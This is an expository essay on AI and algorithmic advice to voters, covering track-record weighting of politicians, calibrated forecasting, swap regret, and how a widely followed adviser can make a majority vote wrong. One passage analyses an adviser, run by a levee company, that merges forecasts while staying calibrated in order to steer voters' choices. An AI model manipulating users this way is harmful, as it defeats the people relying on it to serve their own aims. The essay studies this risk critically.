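Voters can use the weights in three ways. The simplest is to follow the combined forecast. People who don't want to follow an artificial predictor could instead follow a politician chosen at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. After four rounds of the sea-level example, they would follow Party A with a probability of 68%, Party B with 26% and Party C with 6%.

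The algorithm could also score the methods that politicians use, such as relying on published measurements. Voters would then choose among the politicians who use the most successful method, and could consider more than accuracy. Spelda and colleagues think this might make the scheme more politically acceptable. But they acknowledge it might not raise competence, because some politicians may misuse a good method and still attract followers.

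To let new parties join fairly, Spelda and colleagues adopt Schurz's solution, which gives a newcomer the algorithm's own record for the rounds it missed. In the example, the combined forecast has lost 1.36 points after four rounds, so a party that joined then would start with the same loss, behind Party A but ahead of Party B. It would then have to submit a forecast in every round, so that it could not skip the hard ones. The guarantee holds for an unlimited number of newcomers as long as their number grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

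Spelda and colleagues want the advice to reach voters through private channels and to show no sign of personalization. People may lose face if others see them corrected, and personalized advice could make them feel watched. They cite a Twitter experiment by Mosleh and colleagues in which users shared lower-quality content after being publicly corrected. The experiment is evidence against public correction, but it does not show that private scores would work better. A chatbot can give advice privately, but one that remembers its users would conflict with the recommendation against personalization.

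They target undecided voters and do not expect to persuade committed followers of disinformers. This can be enough because the jury theorem can still hold when voters differ in competence, if their average competence is above one half and individual competences vary symmetrically around that average.

### Why exclude nobody

One could instead try to remove unreliable and dishonest politicians from consideration, so that voters follow only best responders. Spelda and colleagues see debunking, the public correction of falsehoods, as a step in this direction. They associate it with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, because someone has to decide in advance whom voters should disregard. Their own scheme starts by weighting all politicians equally and reduces a politician's influence only after failed predictions.

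It also lets politicians recover. Party C would draw level with Party A after ten more rounds if its forecasts became better than Party A's by the same margin that they had been worse. Spelda and colleagues argue that permanent exclusion would look dogmatic and push distrustful voters further away. They cite the philosopher Maya Goldenberg, who found that people are receptive to anti-vaccination messages largely because they distrust scientific institutions. Correcting factual errors does not remove that distrust.

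However, voters may find it hard to tell weighting from exclusion. Party C's supporters would learn that their party had a weight of 0.3%, which is close to no influence. Where the scores come from fact-checks, they would also depend on the kind of organization whose corrections those voters already reject. Spelda and colleagues acknowledge it is an open question whether their scheme would rebuild trust, and think debunking and weighting might work together.

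### Low regret and competence

Low regret does not ensure competence above one half, because regret is measured relative to the best source. If the best of ten parties is right on 45% of yes-or-no questions, voters who follow an algorithm with zero regret would be right less often than if they tossed a coin. Adding a source that always answers "50%" would keep the average loss from rising much above one half, but would not raise competence above one half.

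Schurz claims only that meta-induction is the best available method, and accepts that it may fail if all the sources are poor. The distinction between the best available method and a reliable one came up earlier, when Thorn and Schurz (2012) asked in *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds* whether imitating successful predictors undermines the wisdom of crowds. *Good Listeners, Wise Crowds, and Parasitic Experts* (2012), a published comment on their article, suggests judging both meta-induction and crowds by their absolute reliability instead of comparing them with the alternatives. The jury theorem requires absolute reliability, since a voter has to be right more than half the time however badly others do.

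Spelda and colleagues partly address this problem. They say that majority decisions improve greatly when voters get slightly better at following the best responder, provided that the best responder is usually right. The result depends on that condition, which the algorithm does not ensure.

They also say that their advice never raises the chance that average competence falls below 50%. This may be plausible if competence means following the best politician, but it is false if competence means picking the better option. Suppose voters are right 55% of the time because they know things about their own lives that politicians overlook. If they all followed an adviser whose best source was right 48% of the time instead, their competence could fall below 50%. The algorithm compares politicians only with one another, so it cannot detect this drop unless voters' own judgments are among its sources.

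Another difficulty is the small number of rounds. A yearly measurement provides only four in a four-year term. With ten parties, the regret bound then allows an average regret of 0.54, which is no better than someone could guarantee by always answering "50%". A monthly indicator such as unemployment provides 48 rounds and reduces the bound to 0.15. Spelda and colleagues expect fact-checks to provide more rounds, with software helping fact-checkers process more statements. But checking more of politicians' statements about a tax does not show what the tax will do.

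Spelda and colleagues developed the theory and described how later studies could implement it, but ran no trial with voters. Another comment on Thorn and Schurz, *Applying Formal Social Epistemology to the Real World*, points out that people easily misunderstand formal results about groups when given no context of application. The mathematics does not establish whether people would look at the scores, believe them and change their votes, or whether those changes would make them right more often. A trial of the voting scheme would have to test all of this.

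### From predictions to policies and values

Sea level is a convenient example because the measurements are public and regular. But the sea keeps rising, so any party that predicts a rise will score well. The leaderboard separates parties that accept the trend from those that deny it, but it does little to help a voter choose among the parties that accept it. One party may want to tax carbon and another to build sea walls. If both forecast a rise with 95% confidence, they get the same score, although their policies differ in cost, effect and who pays.

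Spelda and colleagues accept that not every policy question can become a prediction game. They note that a welfare law's effect on poverty is hard to measure, and they limit their claims to repeated questions with measurable answers on highly polarized issues. They add that predictions can help even when they cover only part of an issue, which is a reasonable defense. A voter who learns that one party has been wrong about sea level ten times in a row has learned something relevant, even if it does not settle how they should vote.

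Values are a harder problem because no later event shows whether a value was correct. Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, discusses theories in which democracy is judged by how often it reaches just decisions, and compares the difficulty with that of checking the first thermometers. Checking a thermometer required knowing the temperature, which required a thermometer already known to be accurate. Similarly, checking whether an election was reliable requires knowing which decision was just, and people disagree about that.

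An example in Williams's argument closely resembles the scheme proposed by Spelda and colleagues, though the argument is not about them. William Berger and Adam Sales used survey data to argue that American voters have usually chosen the presidential candidate who was better for economic growth. They estimated that at least five popular votes since 1980 would have gone the other way if voters had judged the economy at random. Williams replies that the candidate who is better for growth may not be the right one, because other considerations may matter more in a particular election. Even when that candidate is the right one, growth may not be the reason. A leaderboard has the same limitation, because it can identify the best predictor of sea level or unemployment without showing who should govern.

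Williams also discusses the misleading claims in the 2016 Brexit campaign. Even if researchers knew exactly which claims were false and how many people believed them, they could not infer from this whether the referendum result was wrong, because voters might have chosen correctly despite the falsehoods, or even because of them. A complete set of fact-checks would therefore give voters good reason to distrust a campaign, but would not be enough to identify the correct vote.

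One possible answer is to score politicians on outcomes that almost everyone wants to avoid. David Estlund's list of such "primary bads" includes war, famine, economic collapse and genocide. He argues that a procedure that avoids them will probably do well on other matters too. Williams doubts such inferences, since a thermometer may be accurate at the boiling point and wrong at other temperatures. Disasters are also rare, so there would be very few rounds to score.

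Williams's objection is strongest if a "correct" vote means a just one. It is weaker if it means a vote that serves the voter's own aims, because voters know something about those aims and need the adviser only for facts and forecasts. Spelda and colleagues recognize that scientific models contain value judgments, for example about what to include, and that the public should help make those judgments, but they don't explain how the public would do so for a leaderboard.

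### Who keeps score

Spelda and colleagues say that populists and other harmful actors cannot manipulate their learning method. This is true at most of manipulation through predictions. The guarantee takes the questions, outcomes and labels as given, so whoever controls them can influence the advice without changing the algorithm.

Suppose Party A has an average loss of 0.1 on climate questions and 0.3 on unemployment, while Party B has 0.4 on climate and 0.2 on unemployment. If both issues count equally, Party A does better, with a loss of 0.20 against 0.30. If unemployment counts for 80%, Party B does better, with 0.24 against 0.26. The ranking changes even though every score is accurate. Separate leaderboards for each issue avoid this problem in a referendum on one issue, but in a general election somebody has to decide how much each issue matters. An adviser that decides this without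 telling the voter may steer their choice.

Spelda and colleagues expect opponents to create rival fact-checks and leaderboards. They think this is more likely for fact-checks than for physical measurements, because the link between a disputed statement and the evidence is often indirect. They reply that only average competence has to stay above one half, and that defenders of reliable information currently have the advantage. But they concede that if competence fell close to one half, voters might no longer know which leaderboard to believe. Telling a reliable leaderboard from a fraudulent one takes much the same skill as telling a reliable politician from a fraudulent one, so the scheme would be least useful where voters most need help judging politicians. Spelda and colleagues therefore present it as one of several tools, including education.

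Less centralized methods would give a scorekeeper less power. Schurz has studied a local form of meta-induction, in which people learn from the most successful predictors among their own contacts. Spelda and colleagues suggest it for cases where central leaderboards would cost too much. But in Schurz's simulations, good predictions do not spread through the network if too few people consider how successful others' predictions have been.

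The proposal appears to have drawn no direct published reply, but related work continues. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) models how people with little background knowledge could learn from experience which experts to trust. *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction* (Herrmann, 2022) applies the same family of algorithms to novices and policy makers who face conflicting experts. A policy maker who repeatedly consults the same experts is better placed to use such an algorithm than a citizen who votes every few years.

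### Advisers to assemblies and to the public

A language model can discuss policies that no leaderboard covers, but its answers lack a comparable track record. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián, 2024) considers using language models instead of human experts to advise an assembly of several hundred elected representatives. The representatives would consult the models, then hold a debate and a vote in which only humans would take part.

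Špecián expects two main benefits. Models are available at any time, while good experts are scarce and busy. Models can also explain technical language, answer follow-up questions and connect fields that human specialists treat separately. Each representative could explore a problem alone before hearing what colleagues think, which might reduce conformity.

Špecián worries more about values than about invented facts. A model's answers emphasize some points over others and frame them in a particular way, and its developers influence both. If many representatives relied on the same model, a company could impose its values on a legislature without anyone having voted for them. Debate is meant to counter this by requiring representatives to justify their claims and state their assumptions. Voting should then cancel out many of the remaining errors, provided that representatives make different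 ones, which is doubtful if they all consult the same model.

Špecián also recommends training representatives to question the models, setting democratic rules for how the models behave and asking the models for dissenting opinions. The argument is conceptual, like that of Spelda and colleagues, and Špecián calls for experiments that compare human and machine advisers. The argument deliberately leaves out general elections. Špecián cites evidence that politicians deliberate better than ordinary citizens and thinks politicians would be harder to manipulate. A citizen who asks a chatbot about the bus measure at home may have no opponent to point out what the answer omitted.

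In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue against any use of language models in formal democratic decision-making. They argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them would lose something even if the decisions improved. They also argue that people with conflicting interests and values need fair and transparent procedures for settling their differences. They see a better use for the models in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

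By this standard, a track-record adviser would be more acceptable if it showed voters how well each party has predicted and left the rest of the judgment to them. Citizens who simply voted as the weighted forecast recommended would still make the final decision, but they would have handed over much of the judgment that Lazar and Manuali want to protect.

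## Giving probabilities so that people with different aims can decide

An adviser can leave more of the judgment to citizens by stating how likely a policy's consequences are, without recommending how to vote. Each citizen then judges those consequences by their own aims, so two people can rightly vote in opposite ways on the same forecast.

Suppose a town votes on whether to build a levee. The adviser estimates a 30% chance that the river will rise high enough to flood the town within ten years. The levee would cost each household $1,000 and prevent all the damage. Without it, a flood would cost a resident by the river $5,000 and a resident on higher ground $2,000. The levee is worth building for a resident if the chance of a flood is higher than the levee's cost divided by the resident's loss. That threshold is 20% for the resident by the river and 50% for the resident on higher ground,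 so at 30% the first should vote yes and the second no. The losses can include anything a resident cares about and can weigh against the cost, such as harm to neighbours.

Any single recommendation would have been wrong for one of them. The adviser would have to know both thresholds to advise each of them correctly, but it can state the probability without knowing either.

### Calibration

The residents can safely act on the 30% only if the adviser's probabilities are reliable. The usual standard is calibration, which means that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) measures departures from this standard. For each probability a forecaster has used, it multiplies the probability by the number of times it was used and takes the difference between the result and the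 number of times the event happened. The calibration error is the sum of these differences. If an adviser says 30% on 100 occasions and the event happens 36 times instead of 30, this adds 6 to the error. A forecaster is well calibrated if the error per forecast goes to zero as the number of forecasts grows.

A single flood cannot show whether a 30% forecast was right, so users need a long record to check calibration. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a measure that limits the harm to any user and can be estimated from a fairly small sample of forecasts and outcomes.

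### Why calibrated forecasts suit every user

Ordinary regret compares a user's choices with the best fixed choice, such as always voting yes. Swap regret compares them with every rule of the form "whenever I did A, I should have done B". A user has no swap regret if, over many rounds, the average gain from the best such rule goes to zero. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commuter who looks back at all the days they took route A and does not wish they had taken route B on those days.

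Anyone who acts on calibrated forecasts has this guarantee. Suppose the levee question comes up 300 times, with forecasts of 10%, 30% and 60% on 100 occasions each, and the river floods on exactly 10, 30 and 60 of them. The riverside resident votes yes at 30% and at 60%. At both forecasts, yes is the better choice if floods happen as often as forecast, and they do. Voting yes on those 200 occasions is therefore also better overall than voting no on all of them. The levees cost $200,000 and prevent $450,000 of damage. On the 100 occasions when the resident votes no, levees would have cost $100,000 and prevented only $50,000 of damage.

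The resident on higher ground votes yes only at 60%, paying $100,000 to prevent $120,000 in losses. Voting yes on the other 200 occasions would have cost $200,000 to prevent $80,000 in losses. Neither resident can gain from a swap, and the same argument works for any other threshold. It requires only that a user's average payoff from a choice depends on how often the event happened.

Calibration is sufficient for this, but a good average score is not. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, about events that happen half the time. The forecaster's average squared error is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. But when the forecaster says 0%, the event still happens 20% of the time, so a user who should act whenever the chance exceeds 10% would do better to ignore the forecasts and act every time.

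### Forecasting for users with unknown aims

*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) connects calibration to good decisions in game theory. It proves that if players repeatedly act on calibrated forecasts of one another's moves, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which no player could gain by a rule that swaps one move for another. It also shows that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated whatever the outcomes, even without knowing what causes them. The forecaster must randomize because, as with yes-or-no verdicts, an opponent could exploit any predictable forecast.

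However, calibration takes many rounds. With Foster and Vohra's method, the total error over T rounds can grow like T to the power 2/3. Later researchers have reduced the exponent slightly, but Rivkin and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee less than about 0.54. Calibration therefore cannot match an algorithm built for a user with known aims, which could achieve an exponent of 1/2.

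Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this limit by setting a weaker requirement. Their U-calibration error is the largest ordinary regret that any user with bounded payoffs could have from trusting the forecasts. It is at most four times the calibration error, and they give a randomized algorithm that keeps it to the order of √T. For a yes-or-no ballot, low ordinary regret is nearly as good as low swap regret. Changing every yes to no is the same as always voting no, and changing every no to yes is the same as always voting yes, so a voter's swap regret is at most twice their ordinary regret.

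With three options the difference can matter. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes forecasts of 25% for events that never happen and 75% for events that always do. These forecasts are badly calibrated but have no U-calibration error. Suppose a flood comes in half the rounds, and a household has three options. Doing nothing costs $10,000 in a flood and $0 otherwise. Using sandbags costs $7,000 in a flood and $2,000 otherwise. Building a levee costs $6,000 either way. If the household trusts the forecasts, it does nothing at 25% and uses sandbags at 75%. It pays $3,500 on average, less than if it had chosen the same option every round, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have saved $1,000 in every flood by building a levee instead of using sandbags.

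*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) shows how to rule out such swaps without full calibration. If the forecaster knows the users' aims, its forecasts need only be right on average over the rounds in which each user takes each action. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) extends the method to users whose aims are unknown. With one yes-or-no event, the probabilities at which a user prefers a given action always form an interval, such as everything from 20% upward. A forecaster that is right on average over every interval therefore serves every user.

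Being right on average over all rounds would not be enough. In an example adapted from Roth and Shi, the forecasts alternate between 49% and 51%, and the event happens after every 49% forecast and never after a 51% forecast. A user who acts whenever the forecast is above 40% acts every time, and has no regret because the event happens half the time. A user with a threshold of 50% acts only after the 51% forecasts, and so is wrong in every round.

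The table compares how fast the bounds grow. The last column gives each bound's average per round after 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of options, so it can be used to compare growth rates but not to predict regret.

| Work | Guarantee for every user | Growth of the total | Average after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra | No swap regret, through calibration | T^(2/3) | 0.10 |
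| Kleinberg and colleagues | No ordinary regret, one event | T^(1/2) | 0.03 |
| Roth and Shi | No swap regret, one event | T^(1/2) | 0.03 |
| Roth and Shi | No swap regret, two quantities | T^(5/8) | 0.07 |
| Hu and Wu | No swap regret, one event, however many options | T^(1/2) | 0.03 |
| Rivkin and colleagues | No swap regret, several quantities | T^(1/2) | 0.03 |

The last row matters most for policy advice, because a levee affects more than floods. Rivkin and colleagues' method for many quantities needs an upper limit on the number of options each user has, and takes far more computation than their method for two quantities. It also assumes that payoffs depend linearly on the quantities forecast. That assumption fails for a resident who could cope with a flood or a recession but not both, because she needs the probability of the two happening together. Ten yes-or-no consequences have 1,024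 possible combinations, each with its own probability to forecast.

### Steering with calibrated forecasts

Noarov and colleagues point out that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. If 30% of towns flood, a forecaster who says 30% about every town is perfectly calibrated.

An adviser can exploit this. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study an adviser who knows the true probabilities, wants users to act in a certain way and must pass a calibration test. In their example, the truthful forecasts of rain are 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, vaguer forecasts of 60% and 40% also pass the test, while exaggerated forecasts of 100% and 0% fail. Jain and Perchet prove that over the long run such an adviser can average truthful forecasts together but cannot make them more extreme.

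Suppose a company that builds levees runs the adviser, and the true chance of a flood is 10% in half the towns and 50% in the rest. If the adviser gives a 30% chance everywhere, it stays calibrated, and riverside residents with a threshold of 20% vote yes in every town. In the safer towns, they pay $1,000 to prevent an expected loss of $500. They still have no swap regret, because floods happen in 30% of the towns where they voted yes, which is above their threshold. The guarantee covers rules based on their own past choices, and those rules cannot separate the safer towns from the others because the adviser has hidden the difference.

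Accuracy scores give some protection here. The merged forecast has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the truthful forecasts, so a rival forecaster that distinguished the two kinds of town would score better. Noarov and colleagues' method can also require forecasts to be right on average within groups that users can observe, such as towns below a dam. A forecast of 30% everywhere would fail this test if the dam accounted for the difference in risk.

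Neither check covers omissions, such as leaving out the tenant's bus line. An adviser influences decisions by choosing which consequences to forecast, even if every forecast is accurate. For example, a resident might oppose a levee if it pushed floodwater into the next village, but she can't judge the levee on that basis if the adviser forecasts floods only in the town.

### How people use stated probabilities

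Most of these theorems assume that users treat a stated probability as true and then choose whatever serves their aims best. People do not always do this, and how a risk is framed can change their response, as with the surgeon's survival and mortality figures. If the riverside resident took 30% to mean "it probably won't happen" and voted no, even a perfectly calibrated forecast would not have served their aims.

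In their results for more than two quantities, Roth and Shi allow for some error by users, who choose at random but are more likely to pick options with higher payoffs. This assumption describes people who make small mistakes better than people who consistently misread probabilities. Rivkin and colleagues cite studies in which people's behavior in certain repeated decisions was consistent with low ordinary regret. Repetition may help people learn what a forecast means for them, but some decisions, such as a town's vote on a levee, are seldom repeated.

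An adviser could help by asking a resident what a flood would cost them and working out the threshold with them. This would make the probability easier to use, but it would also give the adviser another chance to influence the answer.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. As individuals, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test, against people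 with exceptional forecasting records.

The strongest forecasting systems are usually specialized. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them. A citizen who asks an ordinary chatbot may therefore get a somewhat worse forecast than the tournament results suggest. Some specialized forecasts are already public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies, alongside probabilities from human experts and an online forecasting community.

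Policy questions are harder to test. In the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, the 297 scored questions resolved between January and May, whereas the levee forecast covers ten years. Voters also need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to rents with and without the levee. Alexander lists these among the remaining challenges for AI forecasting. As with the bus lines, nobody can score the forecast for the option that voters reject. Forecasts of the river's height are easier to score, because people can measure it whether or not the levee exists.

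### When the forecast is wrong

Suppose the true chance of a flood is 60%, but the adviser says 30%. The riverside resident votes yes either way. The resident on higher ground, whose threshold is 50%, votes no when yes would have been better, and so does everyone else with a threshold between 30% and 60%. A calibrated adviser can still make this error, for example by saying 30% for a group of towns where half have a true chance of 60% and half have a true chance of 0%.

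If thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this mistake misleads 30% of voters, half as many as a verdict of "no" would have misled if everyone had followed it. But all the mistaken votes are on the same side, so support for the levee falls from 60% to 30%, and the town rejects a measure that would have served most of its voters.

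## What one shared adviser does to a majority vote

In the levee example, a wrong forecast misled only some of the voters, but they all erred in the same direction, which reversed the result. The mathematics of the jury theorem shows how many voters must rely on one adviser before its mistakes become the majority's mistakes.

### How large a following is enough

Suppose each voter in a large electorate would be right with probability p when judging alone. A share f of voters copies the same adviser, which is right with probability q, and the rest vote independently. When the adviser is right, all the copiers and a share p of the others vote correctly, so the correct share of the vote is f + (1 − f)p. When the adviser is wrong, all the copiers vote incorrectly, so the correct share is (1 − f)p.

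In a large electorate the actual vote comes out very close to these values. If p is above one half, the majority is right whenever the adviser is. It survives the adviser's errors only while (1 − f)p is more than one half, which means

f < 1 − 1/(2p).

The limit is 16.7% for voters who are right 60% of the time, 9.1% for those right 55% of the time, and only 2% for those right 51% of the time. Below the limit, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right whatever the adviser recommends, while above it the majority is right only as often as the adviser.

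The formula does not include the adviser's accuracy. A more accurate adviser makes fewer mistakes, but the same number of followers is enough to make the majority wrong whenever the adviser is wrong.

The table shows what happens when voters at 60% copy an adviser at 80%.

| Chance that a voter copies | Accuracy of the average voter | Majority of 101 | Majority of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
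| 10% | 62% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 20% | 64% | 87% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last row is the earlier case in which every voter adopts the adviser's answer. With 20% copying, the larger electorate is less reliable. When the adviser is wrong, each vote has a 48% chance of being right. A group of 101 still reaches the right answer about a third of the time by luck, but a million voters almost never do.

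Copying the adviser can improve a small committee's decisions. If eleven voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 75% of the time, so they would do better if they all copied an adviser who is right 80% of the time. With 17 or more voters, the majority is right more than 80% of the time on its own, and full copying makes it worse.

The limit applies even if nobody copies the advice blindly. In this model, f equals the influence of the advice as defined earlier, which is how much the chance of a yes vote changes with the recommendation. If everyone thinks the advice over and it shifts each person's chance of voting yes by 20 percentage points, the result is the same as if a fifth of them had copied it. Above the limit, whoever controls the adviser's answer also controls the result. With voters at 55%, the limit is one voter in eleven.

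### When the voters alone would fail

If p is below one half, a large electorate without an adviser is almost certain to be wrong. An adviser can rescue it when f + (1 − f)p is more than one half, which requires

f > 1 − 1/(2(1 − p)).

If voters are right 45% of the time, the required following is 9.1%. When 10% of a large electorate copies an adviser who is right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy rises from almost zero to 80%, although the average voter is still right only 48.5% of the time. Average competence, which Spelda and colleagues want to keep above one half, is therefore a poor guide to the majority's accuracy here. In the table above, it rises while the majority gets worse.

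The same 10% following has opposite effects on two electorates that would be hard to tell apart. It raises the majority's chance of being right from almost zero to 80% if each voter is right 45% of the time, and lowers it from near certainty to 80% if each is right 55% of the time. Spelda and colleagues have not measured whether voters are right more or less than half the time. If the chance that they are right more than half the time on a given issue is less than 80%, a large electorate would do better on average with the adviser. This argument for shared advice is serious on questions where voters may be badly misled, but weak where they have useful knowledge of their own.

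MS2Discovery's *The Dark Side of the Vote* describes an experiment in which majorities could choose worse than individuals acting alone once some voters had been given a bias. Showing people which policies were popular helped when a minority was biased but did harm when a majority was. In theory, information about how well policies had worked elsewhere should have corrected the bias, but it was ineffective in the experiment. Schemes that rely on voters responding to a record of success may therefore not work.

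### Why a reasonable voter copies

Suppose a voter who is right 60% of the time disagrees with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that the adviser is right and the voter wrong is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The adviser is therefore right in 73% of their disagreements, and a voter who wants to vote correctly should switch. When they agree, there is nothing to switch, so a voter who reasons this way always votes as the adviser recommends.

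The votes then no longer reflect what people privately know. In the vote on the bus lines, one person knows that the morning bus is always full, and another knows that most customers at a certain shop arrive on foot. Neither fact alone outweighs a good adviser's opinion, but a majority vote combining 101 such judgments would have been right 98% of the time.

Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) prove in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* that when an adviser is more accurate than each voter, it is not stable for everyone to vote by their own judgment, even if they care about the group's decision. If all the others vote by their own judgment, one more vote matters only when they are tied. A tie between equally competent voters gives no evidence about which side is right, so the remaining voter compares their own 60% accuracy with the adviser's 80% and follows the adviser. Once everyone follows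 the adviser, no single vote can change the result, so nobody has a reason to switch back.

Kawamura and Vlaseros also identify a better equilibrium, meaning a voting pattern in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. In this equilibrium, voters who disagree with the adviser switch to its side only occasionally. For 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time and an adviser that is right 80% of the time, their formula gives a switching rate of about 2.4%, which raises the majority's accuracy by roughly a quarter of a percentage point over ignoring the adviser. The best rate is this low because the adviser deserves the weight of only about 3.4 of the 101 voters under the log-odds formula for weighting sources. As the electorate grows, the best switching rate falls toward zero.

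### Expert information in the laboratory

Kawamura and Vlaseros tested whether people find the better equilibrium. Groups of seven or fifteen at the University of Edinburgh voted on whether a blue or a yellow box contained a prize. Each participant received a private signal that was right 65% of the time. In some sessions, everyone also saw a public signal that was right 70% of the time. The participants knew both percentages. They played sixty rounds and learned the correct answer and the vote count after each.

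If fifteen voters all follow their private signals, the majority should be correct 88.7% of the time. With the public signal, it should be correct 88.8% of the time in the best equilibrium, but only 70% if everyone follows that signal. In the best equilibrium, participants would keep to their private signal in 97% of the cases where the two signals disagreed, but they did so in 31%. All 360 majority decisions matched the public signal, so the groups were right 70.0% of the time. Groups that never saw a public signal were right 82.8% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

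The results for groups of seven were less clear. These groups chose correctly 73.9% of the time with the public signal and 70.0% without it, which is not a significant difference. Part of the reason is that participants without the public signal voted against their own signal 15% of the time. If they had always followed it, their groups would have been right in about 80% of the rounds.

Participants relied on the public signal about as much at the end as at the beginning, so practice did not help. The signal's greater accuracy mattered more than the fact that it was public. When Kawamura and Vlaseros reduced its accuracy to 60%, below that of the private signals, participants followed their own signal in 82% of the cases where the two disagreed. In another version, the researchers replaced the 70% signal with an equivalent instruction that the prize would be in the blue box 70% of the time.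 Participants then followed their own signal in 60% of disagreements, but the majority still chose blue in 92% of the rounds.

A questionnaire suggests why. Participants chose whether a computer should cast all fifteen votes according to the 70% signal or the fifteen private signals. Among those who had played with the 70% public signal, only 40% chose the private signals, although this would have raised their chance of winning from 70% to 88.7%. Most apparently did not realize how much accuracy a group gains by combining weak signals. Those who answered this question and a similar one correctly followed their own signal in 46% of the cases where it disagreed with the public one, compared with 21% for the rest. But across the versions of the experiment, only 29% of those who understood the advantage expected most of their group to understand it too.

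The experiment supports the theory in a setting that suits it. Kawamura and Vlaseros made the public signal only slightly better than the private ones, so that copying it would make the majority decision less accurate. An expert who was right 90% of the time would have been worth copying even in a group of fifteen. The participants had no reason to distrust the stated accuracy, whereas a citizen has to guess how reliable a chatbot is.

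### Independence once the adviser's answer is known

Spelda and colleagues say that their track-record advice leaves voters' independence intact. This is correct in the sense they mean, which is conditional independence: once we know whether the adviser was right, one voter's being right doesn't change the probability that another is. But the votes are not independent in Condorcet's sense. Suppose half of the voters copy an adviser that is right 80% of the time, and the rest judge for themselves and are right 60% of the time. A randomly chosen voter is then right 70% of the time. Learning that one voter was right makes it more likely that the adviser was right, which raises the probability that the next voter is right to about 76%. If we already know that the adviser was right, that probability is 80%, whether or not the first voter was right.

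Philosophers have good reasons to use this weaker condition. Estlund (1994) pointed out that if opinion leaders always destroyed independence, many voters in any democracy would not count as independent, because parties and the national press influence many people. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence and show that the right one depends on what voters share, such as evidence they all see.

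Conditional independence is a weaker condition, but under it the jury theorem gives near certainty only if voters are right more than half the time in every situation, including those where the shared influence misleads them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence. The voters in the example are right 70% of the time overall, but their votes are independent only once the adviser's answer is fixed, and when that answer is wrong they are right only 30% of the time.

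A later version of the theorem does not require voters to be competent in every situation. In this version, the probability that the majority in a very large group is right equals the probability that the shared facts point toward the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. In the encyclopedia's words, "the group cannot beat the facts". When a group relies heavily on one adviser, the facts include the adviser's answer, so the limit is q.

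Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) conclude that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. They see this as a reason to value education and deliberation, which make little difference in Condorcet's version because any competence above one half is enough to make a very large crowd almost certainly right. But their theorem assumes that voters' competence is, for instance, 52% at least as often as it is 48%. With 20% copying in the table, competence is 48% when the adviser is wrong and 68% when it is right, but never 52%. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that larger groups do better, and here a million voters do worse than 101.

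Goodin and Spiekermann obtain a similar limit with their "best responder", the political actor who makes the best use of the evidence. If voters are independently more likely than not to vote as the best responder would, the majority in a large electorate will almost certainly vote that way too. The majority is then right as often as the best responder, who is wrong when the evidence is misleading. Conditional independence still holds, but it now makes the majority almost certain to agree with the source it follows, whether or not that source is correct.

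### Letting each voter draw a different source

Following a politician drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the algorithm's weights, seems to avoid this problem because neighbours may then follow different people.

In a large electorate, this randomness cancels out. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, about 50%, 30% and 20% of the voters end up following the three sources, and the vote becomes a weighted vote among three opinions. The accuracy of those opinions limits the accuracy of the result, however many people vote. Once one source's weight exceeds one half, its opinion decides every vote.

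Learning makes this more likely because it moves weight toward the best source. A common way to measure concentration is to divide one by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the number of equally weighted sources that would be just as concentrated. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are as concentrated as 2.6 equal sources, and weights of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 are as concentrated as 1.2. In the sea-level example, the leading party's weight passed one half within four rounds.

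Suppose the leading source is right 80% of the time, the other two are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Weights | Equivalent number of sources | Accuracy of the average voter | Accuracy of a large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3 | 73% | 83% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.6 | 75% | 81% |
| 0.9, 0.07, 0.03 | 1.2 | 79% | 80% |

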